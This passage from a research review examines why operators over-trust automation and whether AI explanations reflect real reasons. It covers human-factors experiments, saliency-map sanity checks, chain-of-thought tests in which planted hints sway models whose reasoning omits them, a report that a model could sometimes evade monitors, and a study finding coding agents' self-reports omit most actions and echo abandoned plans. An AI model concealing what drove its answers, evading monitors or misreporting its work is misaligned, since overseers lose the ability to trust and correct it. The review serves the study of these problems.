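Participants could therefore see the Recommender's mistakes. If it overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. If it misjudged the rain, the number beside the symbol was wrong. Before rejecting the advice, participants also had to work out whether a mistake mattered, because in a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the Recommender made a mistake too small to change the answer.

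The following averages are for the 64 participants who saw no confidence labels:

| | Weights only | Full calculation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The full display made people faster, slightly less burdened and more willing to accept good advice, but it didn't measurably help them detect bad advice. In 100 missions, people accepted about four more of the 75 correct recommendations and still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones.

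How could transparency improve accuracy if people caught no more errors? Signal detection theory scores people's ability to tell right advice from wrong as *d*′, and their general leaning towards agreement as *c*. If *H* is the share of right recommendations accepted and *F* the share of wrong ones accepted, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A rise in *H* alone increases *d*′ and pushes *c* below zero, which means more agreement. Both things happened here. On average, *d*′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and *c* went from −0.23 to −0.40. So Tatasciore and colleagues are right that people used the automation more accurately, but the whole gain came from accepting good advice.

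They also report effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accepting right advice was 0.70 without confidence labels and 0.57 with them. The effect on telling right advice from wrong was smaller, at 0.39 without labels and 0.32 with them.

Compared with the practice missions, the Recommender mainly saved time. Before they had its help, the same 64 people chose the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the Recommender, the rates in the table work out at 82 per cent for the simple display and about 86.5 per cent for the full display. The comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and people probably improved afterwards. That improvement would mean the Recommender contributed even less to accuracy.

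Tatasciore and colleagues cite other experiments with similar tasks. In two of their own earlier studies, transparency again increased agreement, and the benefits came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, people who saw more of the reasoning rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

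Gegoff and colleagues found one exception. They told participants how reliable the automation would be in the next set of missions. A fuller display helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Gegoff and colleagues think participants may not have examined the reasons closely when they expected the system to be right. This is a problem for any system good enough to deploy, since its operators will usually expect it to be right.

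### Confidence labels

A display could instead warn people about particular recommendations. For the other 67 participants, Tatasciore and colleagues labelled the Recommender "highly" or "somewhat" confident on each mission. Participants knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the Recommender was in fact right on 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

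People paid attention to the labels, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Even with the full calculation on display, people correctly rejected 75 per cent of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but only 67 per cent when it was highly confident. Their acceptance of right recommendations rose from 89 to 93 per cent.

An older study had found more benefit. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continuously updated display of how confident a decision aid was about icing in flight. Pilots who saw it were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only a quarter of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. Some reported doing so, which meant they also rejected some correct advice. If low-confidence advice were right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all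 of it would do more harm than good.

IMPACT's statements of uncertainty may work better than such labels because they specify what is uncertain. This is a reasonable guess, since no experiment described here has compared the two on the same task.

### Experienced operators in realistic simulators

Students choosing between two vehicles may behave differently from people who do the job. Tatasciore and colleagues say that studies with experts and more realistic tasks have generally supported transparency.

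In one of these studies, from 2024, van de Merwe and colleagues tested 34 navigators with a collision-avoidance system for ships. They varied traffic complexity and how much of the system's reasoning the navigators could see, and measured situation awareness, workload and performance. Tatasciore and colleagues count the study among those that broadly favour transparency, but also cite it as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent. That caution is consistent with the mixed laboratory results on time. Stowers's participants slowed down when they had more to read, while Tatasciore's sped up, perhaps because the charts left them less to calculate. A navigator who has to understand a situation before acting can't count on transparency to save time.

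*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparency in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Its definition of transparency also includes showing what the automation is responsible for and what it is doing.

Drawing on this work, Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish automation of one component from automation that changes how a whole control room operates. Making a single automatic device more transparent is fairly easy. In a larger system, the change may also affect who does which task and how the crew works together, with unexpected effects on performance. Skraaning and Jamieson also found it hard to separate added transparency from other factors in a realistic control room. The realistic setting makes their results more relevant to real plants, but harder to attribute to the explanations alone.

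### What the reviews conclude

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017 and found that showing operators the system's reasons generally improved performance. Adding more information beyond the reasons did not reliably improve it further, and the fullest display was often not the best. Workload did not change in any of the three studies that measured it. The results for trust and usability were inconsistent.

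Several of the researchers behind those studies were more positive, writing in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara's reading fits the results better. In the first convoy experiment, the benefit of the shorter message disappeared with the fullest one, and in the second, giving reasons made little difference to complacency.

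Chen was also a co-author of at least four of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, so early support for the SAT model came largely from the group that proposed it. The later Australian studies are useful partly because another group ran them.

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published a further review in 2020, followed by a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues in 2022 and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in 2023. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise these reviews as indicating that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. They add that their own study found an effect on every outcome it measured, which very few of the reviewed studies did.

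Mercado's participants and Tatasciore's both became more accurate, but only Mercado's caught more of the system's mistakes. That difference matters for supervision, and the word "accurately" in that summary doesn't show it. A manager who reads that transparency improves accuracy might reasonably expect operators to catch more mistakes too, so studies and reviews should report the two rates separately.

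### What limits the evidence

Many of these experiments used students with an hour or two of training and nothing serious at stake. Experienced operators know more about the task but may have less patience for reading explanations. Studies with experts suggest that transparency still helps them, but these studies are fewer and their designs are harder to compare.

The simulated systems also made far more mistakes than most organisations would accept. The IMPACT planner, RoboLeader and the Recommender were all wrong at least a quarter of the time. Researchers need frequent errors to measure anything in a two-hour session, but people who have just seen the system fail are likely to stay alert. Hawley's worry about Patriot crews was that people monitor a system poorly when little goes wrong for a long time. Gegoff's results give some reason to think explanations help less in that situation.

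Rejecting a plan was also unusually easy. When plan A was wrong, plan B was right, so participants never had to come up with their own plan, and they couldn't correctly reject plan A and then choose something worse. In contrast, a ship's navigator who distrusts a proposed turn has to find a better one.

Most of the participants also worked with software that made a proposal and waited for their decision on every mission. An autonomous system carries on unless somebody stops it, so its operator first has to notice that there is something to decide. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experts often supervise automation and intervene if necessary, rather than respond to one proposal at a time. The squad-robot experiments came closer to this kind of monitoring but gave people no way to intervene.

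The last difficulty is that the fuller displays usually gave more information about the task as well as about the system's reasoning. In the convoy experiments, "dense fog" was both RoboLeader's reason and a fact about the road. Tatasciore's bar charts showed how the Recommender had reached its answer, but they also gave participants the adjusted scores, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. Participants could have used these scores to choose a vehicle without thinking about the Recommender. This would produce the observed pattern, because people would reach the right answer sooner and agree with the advice more often when the scores were right, and would choose the same wrong vehicle as the Recommender when the scores were wrong. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing one group the calculated scores without a recommendation. If that group did equally well, the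 benefit would have come from having the scores calculated for them rather than from understanding the system.

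## Why do explanations sometimes lead people to accept wrong decisions?

In Tatasciore's experiment, people who saw the full calculation accepted more good advice but caught no more of the bad advice. In some other experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more bad advice as well.

### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and some answered questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group.

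The study used questions chosen so that the software was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions. In earlier studies, the software had usually been much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the software 87 per cent, and people with the software's help 75 per cent. Even a worthless explanation would have raised those people's scores if it had made them agree with the software more often.

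In each task, one group saw the software's answer and its confidence in it. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most favoured the answer, and for the law school questions it was an argument of one or two sentences.

Every group that had help from the software did better on average than either people or the software alone, but explanations did not significantly improve the results further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the software's answer and confidence figure, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of that answer.

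These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The software got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, their total score stays the same, but they miss one more of the software's eight mistakes.

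For the book reviews, however, explaining the answer improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these mistakes and learned to rely on the software less.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. For some groups, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand to use as explanations. On the beer reviews, 53 per cent of people found these explanations useful, while 38 per cent found the automatic ones useful, but the hand-picked explanations did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

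In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, though it did better than people alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This comparison measures overall performance, so it can't show how many wrong decisions people accepted. The average could also hide a few kinds of explanation that work.

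More recent experiments with language models show how readily people follow a wrong answer that comes with a reason. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint, Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave 359 people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

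In an experiment with puzzles, people who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. People without access to ChatGPT solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

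Every answer came with a rationale, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the rationale contributed. Nguyen's study of drone alerts included a group without explanations, and that group was the best at keeping to a right answer when the software was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. But the AI in that study was designed to be wrong almost every time, so people may behave differently with one that is usually right.

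### A reason as a sign of competence

People may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, because a colleague who can give a reason for a decision has usually thought about it. If so, explanations should make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and the quality of the explanations should matter little. Bansal's results on the beer reviews and law school questions fit this account, as does the finding that the hand-picked phrases did not improve accuracy.

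Anchoring may add to the effect. People who see an answer before they have thought about the question tend to start from that answer and adjust too little. An explanation can make this worse by directing their attention to evidence for that answer. In one of Bansal's examples, a review opened with praise but ended negatively, and a reader who saw only the opening highlighted could easily have stopped there. In 409 written comments from the study's participants, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 of them said they had used the explanations to check the software's reasoning, while 29 had used the highlights to skim.

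### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is largely a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Suppose someone thinks the advice is wrong with probability *p* and would lose *L* by accepting wrong advice. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth the effort *c* when

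*c* < *pL*

In this simplified version of their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier. People would also check less as a system improves, because *p* falls. Gegoff's results fit this, since a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice only when they expected the automation to be unreliable.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out. The software suggested one and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the software was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

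In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers expected the same in 25-by-25 mazes but found no clear reduction.

Other participants then received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information but took far more work to follow. In the medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted route.

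This experiment also gives some evidence against the competence account. If any reason made the software look competent, people should have accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with no explanation, but there was no difference. That comparison was exploratory, though, and a list of turns may be less persuasive than an argument in fluent prose.

In another experiment, with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The effort account predicts this result, but the competence account does not obviously explain it.

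The most effective explanation coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This result has limited practical value, because software that can detect an impossible route could reject it instead of recommending it. A real system could mark its mistakes this way only if another source of information revealed them, such as a second sensor whose readings conflicted with those of the first.

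### Whether a check is possible

Effort helps only if the explanation gives people something to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

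A route through a maze is like a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that someone can check quickly even if finding it took a very long time. Most explanations don't allow such a quick check. A list of the factors that influenced a decision describes how the software reached its answer, but the software can reach a wrong answer for believable reasons.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. People working with the software did better than either could alone in all five tasks where it did, but in only three of the 24 where it did not. In those three, people did just as well when they saw the software's confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. A stronger test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

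Their account has much in common with the effort account, since they also say that an explanation can help just by making a decision easier to check. The two accounts differ when no amount of effort would settle the question. For example, of two people with identical loan applications, one may default while the other repays. A larger reward for accuracy might make someone study the applications for longer, but no explanation could tell them which applicant would default.

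Operators need to be able to check the system's answer without much effort. On Tatasciore's full display, finding a missing symbol and working out whether it changed the answer may have taken as much effort as comparing the two vehicles from scratch, which would explain why the display didn't help people catch mistakes.

An explanation may also let operators verify only part of what they need to check. A highlighted route shows that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to judge which is nearest. The solution space diagram has the same limitation, since operators can use it to verify that a heading is free of conflict but not that it is the best one.

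Operators who accept a wrong decision have not always made a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and uses software that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If that person is unsure and follows the software, they acted sensibly even if the software turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by who was more likely to be right, given what the person knew at the time. This is fairer to operators after an accident, but the likelihood has to be estimated for the kind of case at hand, as with Patriot's two missile symbols.

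### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because they don't examine it, designers could make them think before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing. One made people decide for themselves, then showed them the software's suggestion and let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

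The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The software missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No software | Plain explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
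| Followed the software, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices when the software was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who worked without the software. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, because people followed good advice less often, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. This may be a good tradeoff for a supervisor whose main job is to catch mistakes, but it may not be in a job where most of the value comes from acting quickly on good advice.

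Forcing also made the software seem more complex. When the software was wrong, people did best with the designs they least liked and trusted, much as in the first convoy experiment.

With the forcing designs, people who enjoy demanding mental work became better at the whole task when the software was wrong, while others improved only at spotting the right ingredient. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

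### Evidence for more than one option

An interface could also present evidence for and against several options, without recommending one, and let the person decide. Tim Miller named this approach evaluative AI in 2023. Fok and Weld think it could reduce anchoring, since there is no suggested answer to start from, but they warn that such methods take more time and effort.

Bansal and colleagues tested something close to evaluative AI by showing some participants evidence for the software's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, this reduced the tendency to follow wrong answers, perhaps because the counter-argument kept people reading. In the main study, it made no significant difference to accuracy, and fewer people found the explanations useful. These participants still saw which answer the software preferred, so the study was not a full test of evaluative AI.

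The approach is easiest to imagine for planning, where an operator can compare two routes before anything moves. It works less well once the autonomous system is acting, because the system has to commit to one option even if the operator is still weighing the evidence.

### Confidence and feedback

A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation, and in Bansal's study it was just as useful. The figure was quite informative there, since the software was wrong on seven of the 25 beer reviews where its confidence was lowest and on only one of the other 25. Some participants used a simple rule, such as accepting any answer with a confidence above 85 per cent.

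That rule fails when the software is confident and wrong. It also needs confidence figures that match how often the software is right. The raw figures from Bansal's model did not, so the researchers corrected them using extra data. When they showed evidence for a second answer only when confidence was low, people became less likely to agree with the software's answer in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Buçinca and colleagues displayed the software's confidence when it was unsure and found no significant benefit over plain explanations.

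People can also learn from a system's mistakes. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, and paid them for correct answers. These participants rejected 42 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed 92 per cent of its right answers, compared with 88 per cent in the control group. Unlike the forcing designs, this approach improved people's decisions about both right and wrong answers.

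The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which helped. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. Bansal's participants also got feedback after every review and a bonus for high scores, and explanations still misled them on the beer reviews. Feedback may work best when it reveals a pattern that people can recognise next time.

Operators rarely get feedback this quickly or reliably. A controller who rejects a suggested turn may never find out whether it would have worked. Simulators could provide that feedback by letting operators practise on the kinds of cases a system is known to get wrong, such as the misclassified tracks in Patriot's tests.

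### When there is little time

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes over-reliance worse, although it ought to, since checking takes time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The software recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time and an inferior or wrong one otherwise, always with a short reason. Some people saw this advice from the start, while others saw it only after deciding and could then change their answer.

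In the first experiment, 159 people worked both with and without a timer that allowed about a minute per alien. When they saw the advice from the start, they accepted 51 per cent of the inferior or wrong recommendations without the timer and 56 per cent with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which may have hidden part of its effect.

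The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked either with or without a timer. This time, the timer significantly increased over-reliance among people who saw the advice from the start. When timed, they also accepted more bad recommendations than people who had to decide first, although the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Shaw and Nave found, by contrast, that a time limit made people worse at solving puzzles but not noticeably more likely to follow ChatGPT's wrong answers. They gave some of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Without ChatGPT, the limit cut the success rate from 47 to 33 per cent. Participants who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers 72 per cent of the time with the limit and 75 per cent without it.

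The difference may be due to how people got the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants had to ask for it, and those who asked may already have decided to depend on it. Three quarters of them followed wrong answers even when they had plenty of time, which also left less room for time pressure to raise that share. Swaroop's participants saw the advice whether they wanted it or not, which is closer to the situation of an operator whose screen displays a classification.

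Both experiments gave people much longer than a few seconds, and the participants were not trained operators. Both experiments also always showed a reason with the advice, so we can't tell from them whether explanations become more or less misleading as time runs out. The effort account suggests that an explanation people have no time to check can't help them catch a mistake. It may also push them towards accepting the advice, depending on how far the competence account is right.

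People also accept wrong decisions under time pressure, but most of the remedies are harder to use there because they take time. In Swaroop's first experiment, deciding first added about 17 seconds per alien, with or without the timer. A forced wait of 30 seconds would have used half of the Tornado crew's minute, and showing evidence for several options would take longer still. A confidence figure is quick enough to use, but it needs to be accurate for the kind of case on the screen.

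Swaroop's participants kept their habits from working under a timer after it was removed. Similarly, a crew that always practises at top speed may keep accepting the system's label quickly even when it has time to look again. Instructors could include training cases in which the crew has several minutes and the label is wrong.

When there is no time to check, the operator can only apply a rule she already has. A Patriot crew's rule might have been to fire at once on a ballistic missile symbol but to seek a second source before firing on an anti-radiation missile symbol. Someone would have had to work out that rule before the battle, weighing the risk to friendly aircraft against the danger that waiting would pose to the crew.

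## Are the reasons shown the ones that produced the decision?

Operators with plenty of time can still check the wrong thing. Suppose an autonomous ship can enter a harbour by either of two channels and takes the western one. The screen shows heavy traffic in the eastern channel as the reason. The operator confirms this on the radar and lets the ship continue. In fact, the system chose the western channel because its outdated chart shows deeper water there. The ship runs aground on a new sandbank that the operator had read about that morning. If the screen had shown depth as the reason, she would probably have stopped the ship.

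The displayed reason was true, relevant and easy to verify, but it had not produced the decision. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the decision, while a plausible reason only has to make sense to the person reading it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) applies this distinction to driving software. A faithful reason can also be a bad one. The decision was based on the false assumption that the western channel was deeper, and the operator needed to know that.

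Faithfulness matters less when operators can check the decision itself, as controllers can with the solution space diagram, than when they rely on the reason to decide which facts to check or to predict what the system will do next. The ship's operator, for example, would wrongly expect the ship to take the eastern channel on a quiet day.

Some displays, such as reward bars, are faithful because of how they are built. Researchers have to test saliency maps and generated text by changing something and checking whether the stated reason and the decision respond as they should. They can't compare the stated reason with the true one, because nobody knows how to extract the true one from a large neural network.

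### Altering the model

A saliency map highlights what mattered to a network's decision, so it should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrawing the map. A fully randomised network can no longer recognise objects, so its map should look very different. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomised, while maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed.

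In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could learn them only by memorising each image. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, even though the digit's shape was no longer related to its label.

A saliency map that fails to show what drove a decision can still look convincing because it outlines the object a person would expect to matter. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. An operator judging the map by eye could not tell that it had failed.

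*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Even when a method passes, the test shows only that its map depends on the network, not that the map highlights the right thing.

### Planting a hint

Language models need a different test. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C in the second case, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

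In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues swayed language models whose chains of thought never mentioned those cues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this result and a larger 2025 study by Anthropic, which tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail were not evidence that an explanation gave the real reasons for an answer.

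Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with people were among the least mentioned.

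These percentages are inexact because they depend on how one judges whether a passage acknowledges a hint. When Young compared three automatic ways of classifying the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is far too large to be explained by the choice of classification method.

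Using a simple keyword search, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but fewer answers may mention the hint simply because they are shorter. In either case, an operator who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint, so this may be the most useful result for a designer.

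Planted hints test for one known influence at a time, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still leave out another influence. The exam questions used in these tests are also very different from steering a ship. But Baker and colleagues argue, in Young's summary, that a chain of thought that isn't completely faithful may still help people detect dangerous behaviour if what it says tends to correlate with that behaviour. Researchers call this monitorability, and it can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers pushed it to.

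### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer. Separately, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

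One question concerned a population in which 30 per cent of people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population owns at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and then picked 4.67 per cent. Its answer therefore depended on the written steps.

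On algebra problems like that one, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. The model could answer at least 82 per cent of the science questions without any reasoning, compared with 28 per cent of the algebra problems. It seems to have used the written steps mainly when it could not answer without them. If the same is true of autonomous systems, the text that accompanies routine decisions may be the least informative.

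Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model wasn't just benefiting from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the exact phrasing probably didn't carry hidden information. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, though all of these models are now old.

If the answer stays the same when part of the reasoning is removed, that doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful. As Lanham and colleagues note, the model might have settled on its answer early and then written down the considerations that had led to it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions and also tracks the model's internal states, to find where in the chain the steps most influence the answer.

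*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on driving models that generate a reason before a path. Removing information about the car's own motion and its navigation route made the plans much worse, but removing the written reasoning barely changed them.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, suggests that training that rewards only a good path lets the model ignore its own text, because going straight from the camera images to a path is easier to learn than writing a reason and then following it. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a test of the driving model Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the camera image altered the car's actions while the stated reason stayed the same. In some cases the altered actions were enough to cause a collision, and a supervisor reading the text would have had no warning.

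One way to check whether a driving model's stated reason produced its path is to remove the object named in the reason and generate both the reason and the path again, as *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* does. If the car is slowing because of a cyclist, erasing the cyclist should change its path.

Developers can also try to build in the connection between the reasons and the decision. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training examples from a rule-based planner and writes each reason from the constraints, safety checks and scores that the planner used to choose the path. These reasons are therefore faithful to the planner, but a neural network trained on them could still learn the shortcut, so its developers would need to run the same tests.

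### What agents write about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a job, it also writes a self-report, a summary of what it did, and the developer often reads little else. A self-report is easier to test than a stated reason because the software that runs the agent logs every command and file edit.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 logged actions in all. They compared the plan the agent stated, the log of what it did, and its self-report. To make the three comparable, they sorted the contents of each into six types of action, including reading, writing and executing.

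| Record | Content | Types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit the login code, run the tests | read, write, execute |
| Log | Opened two files, edited two files | read, read, write, write |
| Self-report | Updated the login code; all tests pass | write, execute |

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Here, the first claim matches one edit and the second matches nothing, so the report omits three of the four actions, and its omission is 0.75.

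Recoverability measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model standing in for the reader listed the actions the report implied, and the researchers scored the list from 0 to 1 for how much of it was right and how much of the log it covered. A list of one write and one execute would score 0.33 here.

Repair measures whether the report looks more like the plan than like the log. If *R* is the sequence of actions in the report, *P* the plan and *L* the log, then

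repair = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that two records share in the same order, and |*R*| is the number of actions in the report. In the example, the report shares two actions with the plan and one with the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A negative score would mean that the report was closer to the log.

The average self-report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions, and the average recoverability score was 0.20. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code, so a thin report was normal and did not indicate trouble.

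Agents dropped about 28 per cent of the steps in their plans. The median repair score was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as the log departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. When an agent had largely abandoned its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that this doesn't show intent to mislead. The agent may be using its plan as an outline for the report.

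### How much weight the figures can bear

The 9 per cent figure and the median recoverability score of 0.14 mostly reflect how short the reports are, and developers want summaries to be short. The median report made four claims, and the median session had 59 actions. Each claim could match only one action, so even "Updated all twelve pages" would count as one. An accurate report of four claims could therefore refer to at most 7 per cent of the actions in a session of that length. A list of four correct actions out of 59 would score only 0.13 for recoverability.

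The finding about repair is more worrying, but it follows partly from how repair is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and repair can't be above zero. It can rise only when the agent departs from the plan. This makes the correlation harder to interpret, though it doesn't explain why reports ended up closer to the plan in the most extreme cases.

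Another limit is that all the sessions were about coding, and 83 per cent used the same product, Claude Code. Repair could be measured only in the 2,327 sessions with a recoverable plan, a log and a report. The language model that stood in for the reader was told not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, while a real developer would guess that an agent had read a file before editing it.

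The study also could not establish how often the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used another language model to label whether the log supported each claim, and checked 99 of its labels by hand. The model had labelled 67 per cent of these claims as supported, but the human coder labelled only 36 per cent as supported. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3 per cent unsupported claims.

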